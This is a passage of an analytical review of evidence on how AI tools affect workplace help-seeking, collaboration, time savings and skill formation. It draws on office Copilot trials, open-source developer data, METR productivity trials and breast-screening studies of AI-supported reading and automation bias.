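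They also conclude that non-managers' relationships are more vulnerable. Junior staff did score 0.50 points lower on help-seeking than managers, and senior non-managers scored 0.41 points lower. But this comparison covers only scenarios with AI. The same employees might also ask for less help than managers when nobody uses AI, in which case AI would not be the cause. The sample also included only 21 managers.

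### Wanting company and offering help

The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023), which reports four studies with 794 participants in total. The researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots were common at work, and most of the AI systems did specialised jobs such as matching buyers to properties or forecasting a company's finances.

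Tang and colleagues argue that people respond to a lack of company much as they respond to other unmet needs. A person who works all day with an AI system may treat it partly as a coworker but gets no smile or sign of approval in return. This lack of company could make some people seek out and help others, which would strengthen relationships. It could also make people lonely, and they might still feel lonely at home.

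They tested this in four ways:

- In Taiwan, 166 engineers at a biomedical company reported how often they worked with AI. A coworker later rated how much each engineer helped others, and a family member reported on the engineer's sleep and drinking.
- In Indonesia, 120 property consultants spent three days either using AI as much as possible or not using it at all, as decided by random assignment.
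- In the United States, 214 working adults gave business advice to an imaginary lemonade stand, with or without a talking AI adviser.
- In Malaysia, 294 employees of a technology company took part in another three-day experiment like the Indonesian one.

In all four studies, people who worked more with AI felt a greater need for company and felt lonelier. Both differences were very large among the Indonesian consultants, at more than one standard deviation. People who felt lonelier also had more trouble sleeping, according to their own reports or their families'. The effects on the need for company were stronger among people who tend to worry about losing close relationships.

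Tang and colleagues report an indirect effect of AI use on helping. People who used AI felt a greater need for company, and people with a greater need for company helped more. This does not show that AI users helped more overall. In the first three studies, the simple correlations between AI use and helping were 0.10, 0.12 and −0.06, none statistically significant. The American study measured only people's intention to help colleagues later that day.

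The overall link may be weak partly because loneliness reduces helping. In the American study, lonelier participants were less inclined to help colleagues (a correlation of −0.25), but loneliness and helping were almost unrelated among the Taiwanese engineers and the Indonesian consultants. Random assignment supports a causal claim only for the first step, from AI use to the need for company. Sociable people may both want company and help others for reasons unrelated to AI, and the experiments cannot distinguish this from an effect of AI.

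Tang and colleagues also asked participants how often they interacted with coworkers. They used the answers only as a background variable, but these bear directly on whether AI replaces contact with colleagues. The Taiwanese engineers who used AI more did not report less interaction (a correlation of −0.03), and neither did the Indonesian consultants whom the researchers had told to use it (0.10). So people could feel lonelier without interacting less with their colleagues, at least by their own account.

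The comparison group in the two workplace experiments was also unusual, because these employees normally worked with AI and had to manage without it for three days. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the novelty or inconvenience of losing a familiar tool. Everyone also knew which instruction they had received, which can influence how people report their feelings. Today's chatbots converse much more naturally than those systems did, so they might satisfy more of people's need for company or replace more of their contact with colleagues.

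Chow and colleagues studied asking for help, while Tang and colleagues studied giving it. The same person can ask for less help and give more. But much of the help people give is requested, so if everyone asks less, colleagues who want to help will have to notice problems that nobody has mentioned.

### What people do with the time they save

If AI freed two hours a week for people in the Copilot trial, they apparently did not spend any of it with colleagues, at least not in scheduled video meetings. The newest version of the paper reports no detectable change in the amount or mix of tasks people did, and the May 2025 version reports no significant increase in the number of documents they completed.

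Dillon and colleagues report that users worked about 20 minutes less a week outside their regular hours, so some of the time saved came from evenings and weekends. Users also had more long stretches without email, which suit concentrated work, but this does not show that they concentrated. The rest of the time might have gone into other programs, conversations at someone's desk or longer lunches, none of which appear in the main results. People may therefore have spent more time with colleagues in person, but the trial gives no particular reason to think so.

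*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees, based on observation and interviews. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often on their own initiative. Some took on tasks that specialists used to do. Engineers then spent extra time reviewing and correcting colleagues' AI-assisted work, partly through chat threads and brief conversations at people's desks.

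AI gave people at this company new reasons to talk, though the engineers may have preferred fewer of these conversations. The study shows clearly how this extra work can arise, but it covers one company and has no comparison group, so it cannot establish how much of the intensification was due to AI.

The two accounts do not necessarily conflict. Most Copilot users in the trial were the only people on their team, or almost the only ones, who had the new tool, and their responsibilities stayed the same. At a technology company where many people use more capable AI, everyone's expectations may rise together. Broader employment data are closer to the Copilot result. Dillon and colleagues cite research in Denmark by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that the spread of chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours.

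A manager who multiplies two hours saved by the number of licences gets an estimate of the total time saved. That estimate does not account for any extra checking that people passed on to somebody else, or for what they no longer learn because they read a summary instead of the whole email chain.

### A trial that records who asks whom

A field experiment planned for the second half of 2026 could supply the missing evidence on how often people ask for help. In *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, De Stefano and Oseguera (2026) registered a plan to hire 330 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work. About 110 would work alone and 220 in pairs, and half of each group would have access to AI. All would produce a real piece of work and could consult a supervisor who has information they need about the client firm.

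The researchers plan to log every exchange with a teammate, the supervisor or the AI. They want to know how often people consult each other, whether they do so before or after drafting their own part, and what they talk about. The timing matters because a pair could have the same number of conversations but move them to the end, commenting on finished drafts instead of developing ideas together, and a simple count would not detect that change.

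The researchers can also test whether people with AI stop asking even for information that only the supervisor has. If they do, AI may have changed their willingness to ask, not just their need to. The researchers will also vary how some pairs earn their bonus. Some people's bonuses will depend on outside experts' ratings of their work, and others' on their partner's opinion of them, which gives the second group a stronger reason to collaborate.

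The work was due to finish on 30 November 2026 and the trial is due to end in February 2027, so results are unlikely before then. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the trial can reliably detect only changes in collaboration of about 0.40 standard deviations or more, while the average fall in Chow and colleagues' scenarios was at most about a third of a standard deviation. The trial's 110 pairs could easily be too few to detect an effect of that size.

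Freelancers on a short contract also have little history with their partners and may never work with them again, so they are owed fewer favours and have less to lose by skipping a conversation than people who share an office for years. The plan mentions effects on learning, but the outcomes listed in the public registration do not include a test of what participants can do afterwards without AI.

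## Software developers: fewer exchanges with peers, and what they learn

Many software developers contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Most of these projects are on GitHub, a website that records who wrote each piece of code, who reported a fault and who reviewed a proposed change. These records let researchers see some of the exchanges about work problems that counts of emails and meetings miss. The records suggest that an AI assistant moved developers towards working alone, though probably by less than the published figures imply. Developers have also taken part in a randomized test of what people learn while using AI, and in trials that compare how much time they thought they had saved with how much they actually saved.

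### Free Copilot on one side of a line

GitHub Copilot, a different product from the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, suggests code while a developer types. GitHub began selling it to individuals in June 2022 for $10 a month, but gave it free to the maintainers of leading open-source projects. Maintainers run a project and decide which changes to accept. GitHub ranked the projects by a secret formula, and a maintainer qualified if a project ranked above a cutoff. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used this rule as a natural experiment.

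A developer whose project ranks just inside the cutoff should differ very little from one whose project ranks just outside it, except in what Copilot costs them. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The researchers set the cutoff at zero, gave better-ranked projects negative numbers, and fitted this equation to developers within 100 places of the cutoff:

Activity = β₀ + β₁ × Eligible + β₂ × Ranking + β₃ × (Eligible × Ranking) + error

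"Eligible" is 1 for developers who qualified for free access and 0 for the rest. The terms with β₂ and β₃ let activity change gradually with rank, at a different rate on each side of the cutoff. β₁ measures the jump in activity at the cutoff. If nothing else changes abruptly there, free access caused the jump.

Developers would have struggled to manipulate their eligibility, because they did not know the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues also found no unusual cluster of developers just inside the cutoff. GitHub did not tell developers that they qualified, so many never found out. Near the cutoff, about 16% of eligible developers used Copilot at least once, compared with about 10% of the others, who could still pay for it or use a free trial.

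### Less project management and fewer peers

The share of eligible developers' recorded activity spent on coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44%, while the share spent on project management fell by ten points, from about 40%. Project management here includes discussing reported faults, assigning work and reviewing other people's changes, so much of it involves contact with other developers. Eligible developers also worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, from a baseline of 22.

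These effects look too large for the number of people who used Copilot. The averages cover all eligible developers, but only about one in six of those near the cutoff ever tried it. If all of them had spent the typical 40% of their activity on managing projects and then stopped entirely, the average would have fallen by about 6.5 points, not the estimated ten. If they had all stopped working with anyone else, the average number of peers would have dropped from 22 to about 18, but the estimate implies a drop to about five.

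Copilot users may have been unusually heavy collaborators, and more people started using it in the second year, but some other difference between developers on either side of the cutoff probably also contributed. The direction of the shift is more credible than its size, because Hoffmann and colleagues found the same shift in coding both when they compared changes over time and when they matched similar developers.

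The effects peaked about nine months after the launch, then settled at roughly a quarter of the peak for coding and a little under a third for project management. Some developers may have lost free access when GitHub rechecked who qualified after a year, and others may have gone back to old habits.

Developers with free access to Copilot sent more code directly to projects and started more new ones. They made slightly fewer formal proposals to change other people's projects, asked for fewer reviews and assigned fewer problems to others. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the developers needed less help from people because Copilot could supply it.

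Moving to smaller projects could produce much the same data, because a developer who starts a new project has few people there to consult. That developer has less contact with peers but has not necessarily replaced their help with AI. Maintainers also answer more requests than they make, so a fall in their project management may mean that they gave less help rather than asked for less.

The same developers worked in about 15 more projects that were new to them and encountered 22% more new programming languages. Their experience broadened, but this does not show whether they became more skilled. A developer can contribute to a project in a new language because Copilot wrote the difficult lines, and the researchers could not see the code or how people had used Copilot to write it.

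The shift was larger among developers with fewer followers, less time on GitHub or less central positions in their projects. These developers probably have the most to learn from others, so losing contact might harm them more. The study did not measure what they learned.

The records also leave out private projects, where people may have kept working together. About 46% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity. GitHub supported the research financially, and two of the five researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

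### Fewer public questions, more comments on code

Developers have also long asked strangers for help, especially on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. In a 2024 article, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with Russian- and Chinese-language equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Experienced and inexperienced users both posted less.

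The decline has continued, and by the end of 2025 people were posting only a few thousand new questions a month on Stack Overflow, compared with roughly 200,000 at the peak in the mid-2010s. The decline began well before ChatGPT, so AI does not explain all of it. A public answer can help thousands of later readers, who usually get nothing from an answer a chatbot gives someone else. The decline therefore leaves other developers with fewer answers to read, even if everyone who switched to a chatbot got a better one.

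Inside companies, AI can also give developers more to discuss. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out a whole coding task with little supervision, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Developers produced more code, but the wait for review limited how much software they finished.

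A developer with an agent may therefore ask fewer questions before writing code and receive more comments afterwards. Review comments can teach the developer something, particularly when they explain what is wrong. But the developer may pass a comment on agent-written code back to the agent, and the number of comments does not indicate whether anyone learned from them.

### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

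In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that employees had begun to take questions they used to ask colleagues to Claude, the company's AI model, first. One employee sent Claude 80–90% of their questions but also said they asked far more questions than before, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether they asked colleagues fewer. Someone who asks five times as many questions and takes 80% of them to Claude still asks colleagues as many as before.

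About half of the staff said that collaboration in their teams had not changed. Others worked with Claude more than with any colleague, and some were glad not to take up people's time. Several mentioned mentoring, including a senior engineer who was sad that junior staff came with questions less often. Still, the engineer thought that junior staff got better answers from Claude and learned faster, although nobody tested whether they did.

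Employees also said they could do a wider range of work. Engineers who normally work on servers and databases built user interfaces, and researchers made their own data visualisations. When designers admired one engineer's interface, the engineer said that Claude had made it, adding, "I just prompted it".

At the same time, some engineers feared they were losing deeper skills. One pointed out that a person hunting for a difficult fault reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't learn this. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask an AI.

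Several developers worried that they would become worse at checking Claude's work, which is close to what Bainbridge predicted for operators of automated plants. Some occasionally solved problems without Claude to stay in practice. Others were relaxed about losing skills, and one said the skills "could come back if they ever needed to".

These are perceptions, and Anthropic acknowledges their weaknesses. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Of the 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% replied, and the remaining participants answered open invitations. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has an interest in favourable findings, and its employees may have exaggerated the benefits. That bias would not explain their complaints about lost contact and fading skills, which are probably sincere. However, the researchers did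 not test anyone's skills without AI.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that gave people such a test. The trial studied never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) rather than deskilling (losing one). Both researchers worked with Anthropic too, Shen through a fellowship and Tamkin as an employee.

The 52 participants used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write both solutions in full. Afterwards, without AI, everyone took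 a quiz that tested whether they understood the main ideas, could read Trio code and could find errors in it.

Participants who had used AI scored about 50% on average, and those who had not scored about 67%. A gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report it as 17 percentage points, but the difference they give in raw marks, 4.15 out of 27, is about 15 percentage points. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience.

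The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The time limit may have hidden part of the difference, because four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second task and their recorded times were capped at 35 minutes. Everyone with AI finished that task.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI clearly saved time. The participants without AI lost time on ordinary Python details unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added hints about these for the main trial. An assistant that can clear up such details would probably save more time in everyday work than it did in the main trial. But the AI users in the pilot also scored lower on the quiz.

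Errors may explain much of the gap in scores. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, and the typical AI user ran into one. To resolve some error messages, a programmer has to work out how Trio handles its operations, and the two groups differed most on the quiz questions about debugging. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers could not test it directly because they did not vary the number of errors independently.

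The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not measure what people would remember a month later. Participants also received a flat $150 and did not need to know Trio for a job, so they had less reason to learn it than an employee would. Nobody could ask a colleague for help, so the trial does not compare a chatbot's help with a person's.

### Six ways of using the chatbot

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by what they asked for.

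| What participants did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
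| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who delegated everything to the AI were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes compared with about 23 for people without AI, but they scored 28 points lower than that group on the quiz. People who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code took the longest and learned the least, perhaps because they were struggling to begin with.

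The people who asked the AI only about concepts did the coding themselves. They scored about as well as the group without AI and took about as long. The two people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about that code scored highest, which suggests that having AI write code need not prevent learning if the person then works to understand it.

But the largest group had only seven members, and one strong programmer could easily account for the score of a group of two. Participants also chose how to use the chatbot. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or already better at this kind of programming, in which case telling everyone to copy them would help less than the table implies. Settling this would require a trial that assigns people to different ways of using AI.

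The recordings also suggest that time may be a poor measure of deliberation effort. Some participants typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer but did not score noticeably higher on the quiz. Others spent several minutes writing a single question while rereading the instructions, and may have learned something by doing so.

Programmers now often use agents that need far fewer instructions than this chatbot did. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can finish a task with even less thought. That is plausible for people who accept the result without question, but the trial did not include agents. An agent could also explain its work on request, and the trial does not show how many people would ask.

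### Time believed saved and time measured

Judging AI assistance by the time it saves leaves out its effect on people's skills, and estimates of the time saved are sometimes wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the best-known case of such an error. The researchers, at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average.

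The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and models from Anthropic that were among the best available between February and June 2025. The developers logged their own working time and recorded their screens for much of it.

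The table compares what people expected with the measurements, including those from METR's later trial. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 20% less |
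| Measured, early 2025 (16 developers) | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Measured, late 2025 (10 of the same developers) | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Measured, late 2025 (47 new developers) | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

After weeks of using AI, the developers were still convinced that it had saved them time. They never did the same task both with and without it, so they had to guess how long each task would have taken the other way. They may also have mistaken less effort for less time, since waiting for an assistant is easier than writing code.

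The slowdown occurred among developers who knew their projects very well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and their reviewers had high standards. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to future models. They cited an earlier experiment in which programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. That task is much like the examples AI models learn from.

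METR began a second trial in August 2025, and its results suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include no change. People's reluctance to work without AI also distorted the comparison. METR (2026) reports in a February update that some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

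The trial therefore lacked many of the tasks on which AI probably saves the most time. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged developers from taking part. Some developers found it hard to record their time because they did other things while an AI agent worked. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

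Estimates without a control group are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent believed that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the researchers asked. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive but nonessential dashboard. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

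Records of AI use have the same problem. A METR researcher had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without it. The estimates, published in February (METR, 2026), imply that the colleagues completed those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher treats these figures as a rough upper limit, because the model tended to overestimate the time people would need and the transcripts covered only tasks for which people chose to use AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings produces at most 2.5 times as much overall.

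The newest evidence, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), is a pilot that compares AI models with each other. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved in the full eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot does not measure how much time either model saves compared with working without one.

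The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early 2025, not to today's tools. Most developers are probably faster with AI now, but nobody has measured well by how much. The finding that people can badly misjudge their own time savings may hold for longer, though it also comes from 16 people.

METR's trials did not test what developers learned or forgot. Ten developers took part in both trials and did some tasks without AI each time, but it is hard to tell from their times whether they had become slower at working unaided. The tasks were different, and by the second trial many participants were holding back the work they least wanted to do without AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, but developers who are reluctant to work unaided may still be fully able to.

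## Breast screening: software in place of the second reader

Developers who ask an AI assistant before a colleague usually choose to do so. In breast screening, a health service can make it a rule that software does much of the work of a second radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images). In a Swedish trial of such a rule, screening detected more cancers with little more than half the usual reading. Smaller experiments show that radiologists often make mistakes when the software does.

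Screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Under double reading, two radiologists judge each mammogram independently, and a meeting settles the case if necessary. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes the work as repetitive, with radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. European guidelines recommend double reading, but many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it easily.

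The two readers don't need to talk to each other. A second reader who doesn't know the first one's answer can notice a cancer that the first overlooked. Colleagues meet afterwards to discuss the difficult cases.

### One reader for most women

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to double reading without AI or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. About 92% of the women in this group therefore had a single reader.

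The program also marked suspicious areas on the images. Readers could see the risk score from the start, but the researchers told them to turn on the marks only after they had read the images themselves. For the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest scores, readers were to call the woman back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". Readers who know an examination is low-risk should call back fewer healthy women, and those who know it is high-risk should overlook fewer cancers. Unlike the score, a second radiologist's opinion isn't available to the first reader while they judge the images.

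### What the results mean for 10,000 women

A single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught. To check for this, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The table gives the trial's results per 10,000 women.

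| Per 10,000 women | Double reading, no AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 50 | 64 | 14 more |
| Women called back for tests | 194 | 209 | 15 more |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 145 | 146 | 1 more |
| Interval cancers | 18 | 16 | 2 fewer |
| Readings by radiologists | 20,700 | 11,500 | 9,200 fewer |
| Consensus meetings | 370 | 381 | 11 more |

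Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings, and they called back almost the same number of healthy women. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had planned the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

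Radiologists found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only two fewer appeared between screenings. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light before the next round. Finding cancers earlier may make them easier to treat, but some of these might never have caused harm, a problem known as overdiagnosis. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers in the trial were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. However, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

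The trial also tested two changes together, removing a reader and helping the one who remained, so it can't separate their effects. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which one reader with AI found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI did better because it used different software or because its readers could see the AI's scores and marks.

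Readers still used their own judgment, calling back only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to call back all but the obvious false alarms. The increase in detection was about 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers got used to the AI and trusted it more over time, though chance could also explain the change.

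### Fewer second opinions, but as many meetings

AI replaced most second opinions without reducing formal discussion between colleagues. Radiologists took 3.8% of cases to a consensus meeting in the AI group, compared with 3.7% under double reading. Time in meetings also barely changed in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, but screening readers have a clearer reason to keep meeting, because their procedure includes a meeting for difficult cases.

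Radiologists may still lose a way of learning. When a colleague catches a cancer that a radiologist passed as normal, the radiologist can find out within days. Someone who reads alone may find out only when the woman develops symptoms, if at all. The trial did not measure how much radiologists learn from disagreeing with each other.

Hernström and colleagues expect radiologists to spend the time saved on more complex work with patients. Claims that AI saves time often include this expectation, but the trial did not test it. The 44% reduction is also in the number of readings, not in the time spent on them, and a reading with AI marks on the screen can take longer than one without.

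The trial is poorly suited to detecting a loss of skill because its 16 radiologists never stopped reading without AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, and almost two-thirds of all readings in the trial were for the group without AI. Having the same people read for both groups made the comparison fairer, but it also kept them in practice.

If working with AI had made the radiologists worse at reading mammograms without it, they would have detected fewer cancers in the double-reading group, and AI's advantage would have looked larger than it was. The detection rate in that group was 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 5.0 in the whole trial. This is no clear sign of a decline, although a small one would not show in these figures. Sánchez searched for studies of how doctors performed without AI after they had used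 it, and found direct evidence of a loss only in colonoscopy.

### When the software gives a wrong rating

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when AI is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists thought an AI system had produced, though the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

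| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

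Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own, so we can't tell from these figures how much harm the wrong advice did. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a real system's would be, and no patient depended on the answers.

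AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with it, and finally with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding, they followed incorrect ratings in 36% of cases. The rate was 42% among the least experienced and 30% among the most experienced.

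In other cases, the radiologists recorded their own rating first. They still changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 34% of those cases. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because some radiologists who followed wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Still, deciding first seems to have offered little protection, even though radiologists often recommend it.

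With heatmaps, both rates fell by about half. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, a far higher proportion than in screening.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which experience protected readers of brain scans from the AI's false alarms. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment doesn't establish that experts are immune.

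Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Double reading avoids this problem as long as the second radiologist doesn't know the first one's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting. This arrangement also keeps the radiologists' first judgements independent, but it does not reduce the number of readings as much as MASAI did.

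### Cancers the software does not mark

An AI system can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge 60 cases. Six weeks later, the readers judged the same cases with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it.

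This looks like automation bias by omission. But the readers also did better on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, correctly dismissing 39% of them with AI and 21% without it. They may have become less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would explain both changes. Alternatively, the low scores on many of the marks may have reassured them.

The readers' eyes moved in almost the same way with AI as without it. On the cancers that the AI missed, they fixed on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. This small difference is unlikely to explain why they missed so many more cancers with AI. They may have looked at the right place and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

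A system that marks more areas would miss fewer cancers but would take longer to use. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers spent about 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found the same shift in attention. Radiologists were more accurate with AI on 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. This helps when the software marks the right areas, but leaves less attention for any cancer it misses.

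These experiments can be consistent with MASAI, because the net effect of the software depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' detection of those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking study. Readers would then miss about three more cancers, which they could offset by detecting the other 90 about four percentage points more often. In the eye-tracking study, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so readers would need a gain of 17 points on the other 26. MASAI's readers found more cancers overall, so any such losses were smaller than the gains, but the trial did not count the cancers they overlooked because the software gave a low score.

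Readers could also become less careful when cancers are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. A radiologist who knows that an examination is low-risk has good reason to expect no cancer. Interval cancers in MASAI are the best available check on this danger, and they did not increase.

Before modern AI, American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious areas. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit, as Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Other research found that CAD could make radiologists perform worse. Modern AI is more accurate, and a large randomized trial supports it, which was not true of CAD when clinics adopted it.

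### Learning to read mammograms with AI

All but two of MASAI's radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms. The trial therefore shows how people who had already learned the skill performed with AI. A trainee who mostly sees mammograms that software has already scored may learn the skill differently.

Trainees often improve the most when they use AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, residents (doctors training in a specialty) improved more than consultants, and senior residents with AI came close to consultants' accuracy. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten Romanian residents rate 223 breasts, then reconsider their ratings four weeks later with AI. The residents changed 9.7% of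 the ratings. Of the breasts that experts placed in the two most suspicious categories, residents also placed 72% there before using AI and 82% after. Some of this improvement may have come from a second look, because no group reread the images without AI. Neither study shows what the residents learned.

Residents can also follow wrong AI advice after classifying an image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with deliberately wrong AI estimates. In 19% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still followed the AI to the wrong decision about what to do for the patient.

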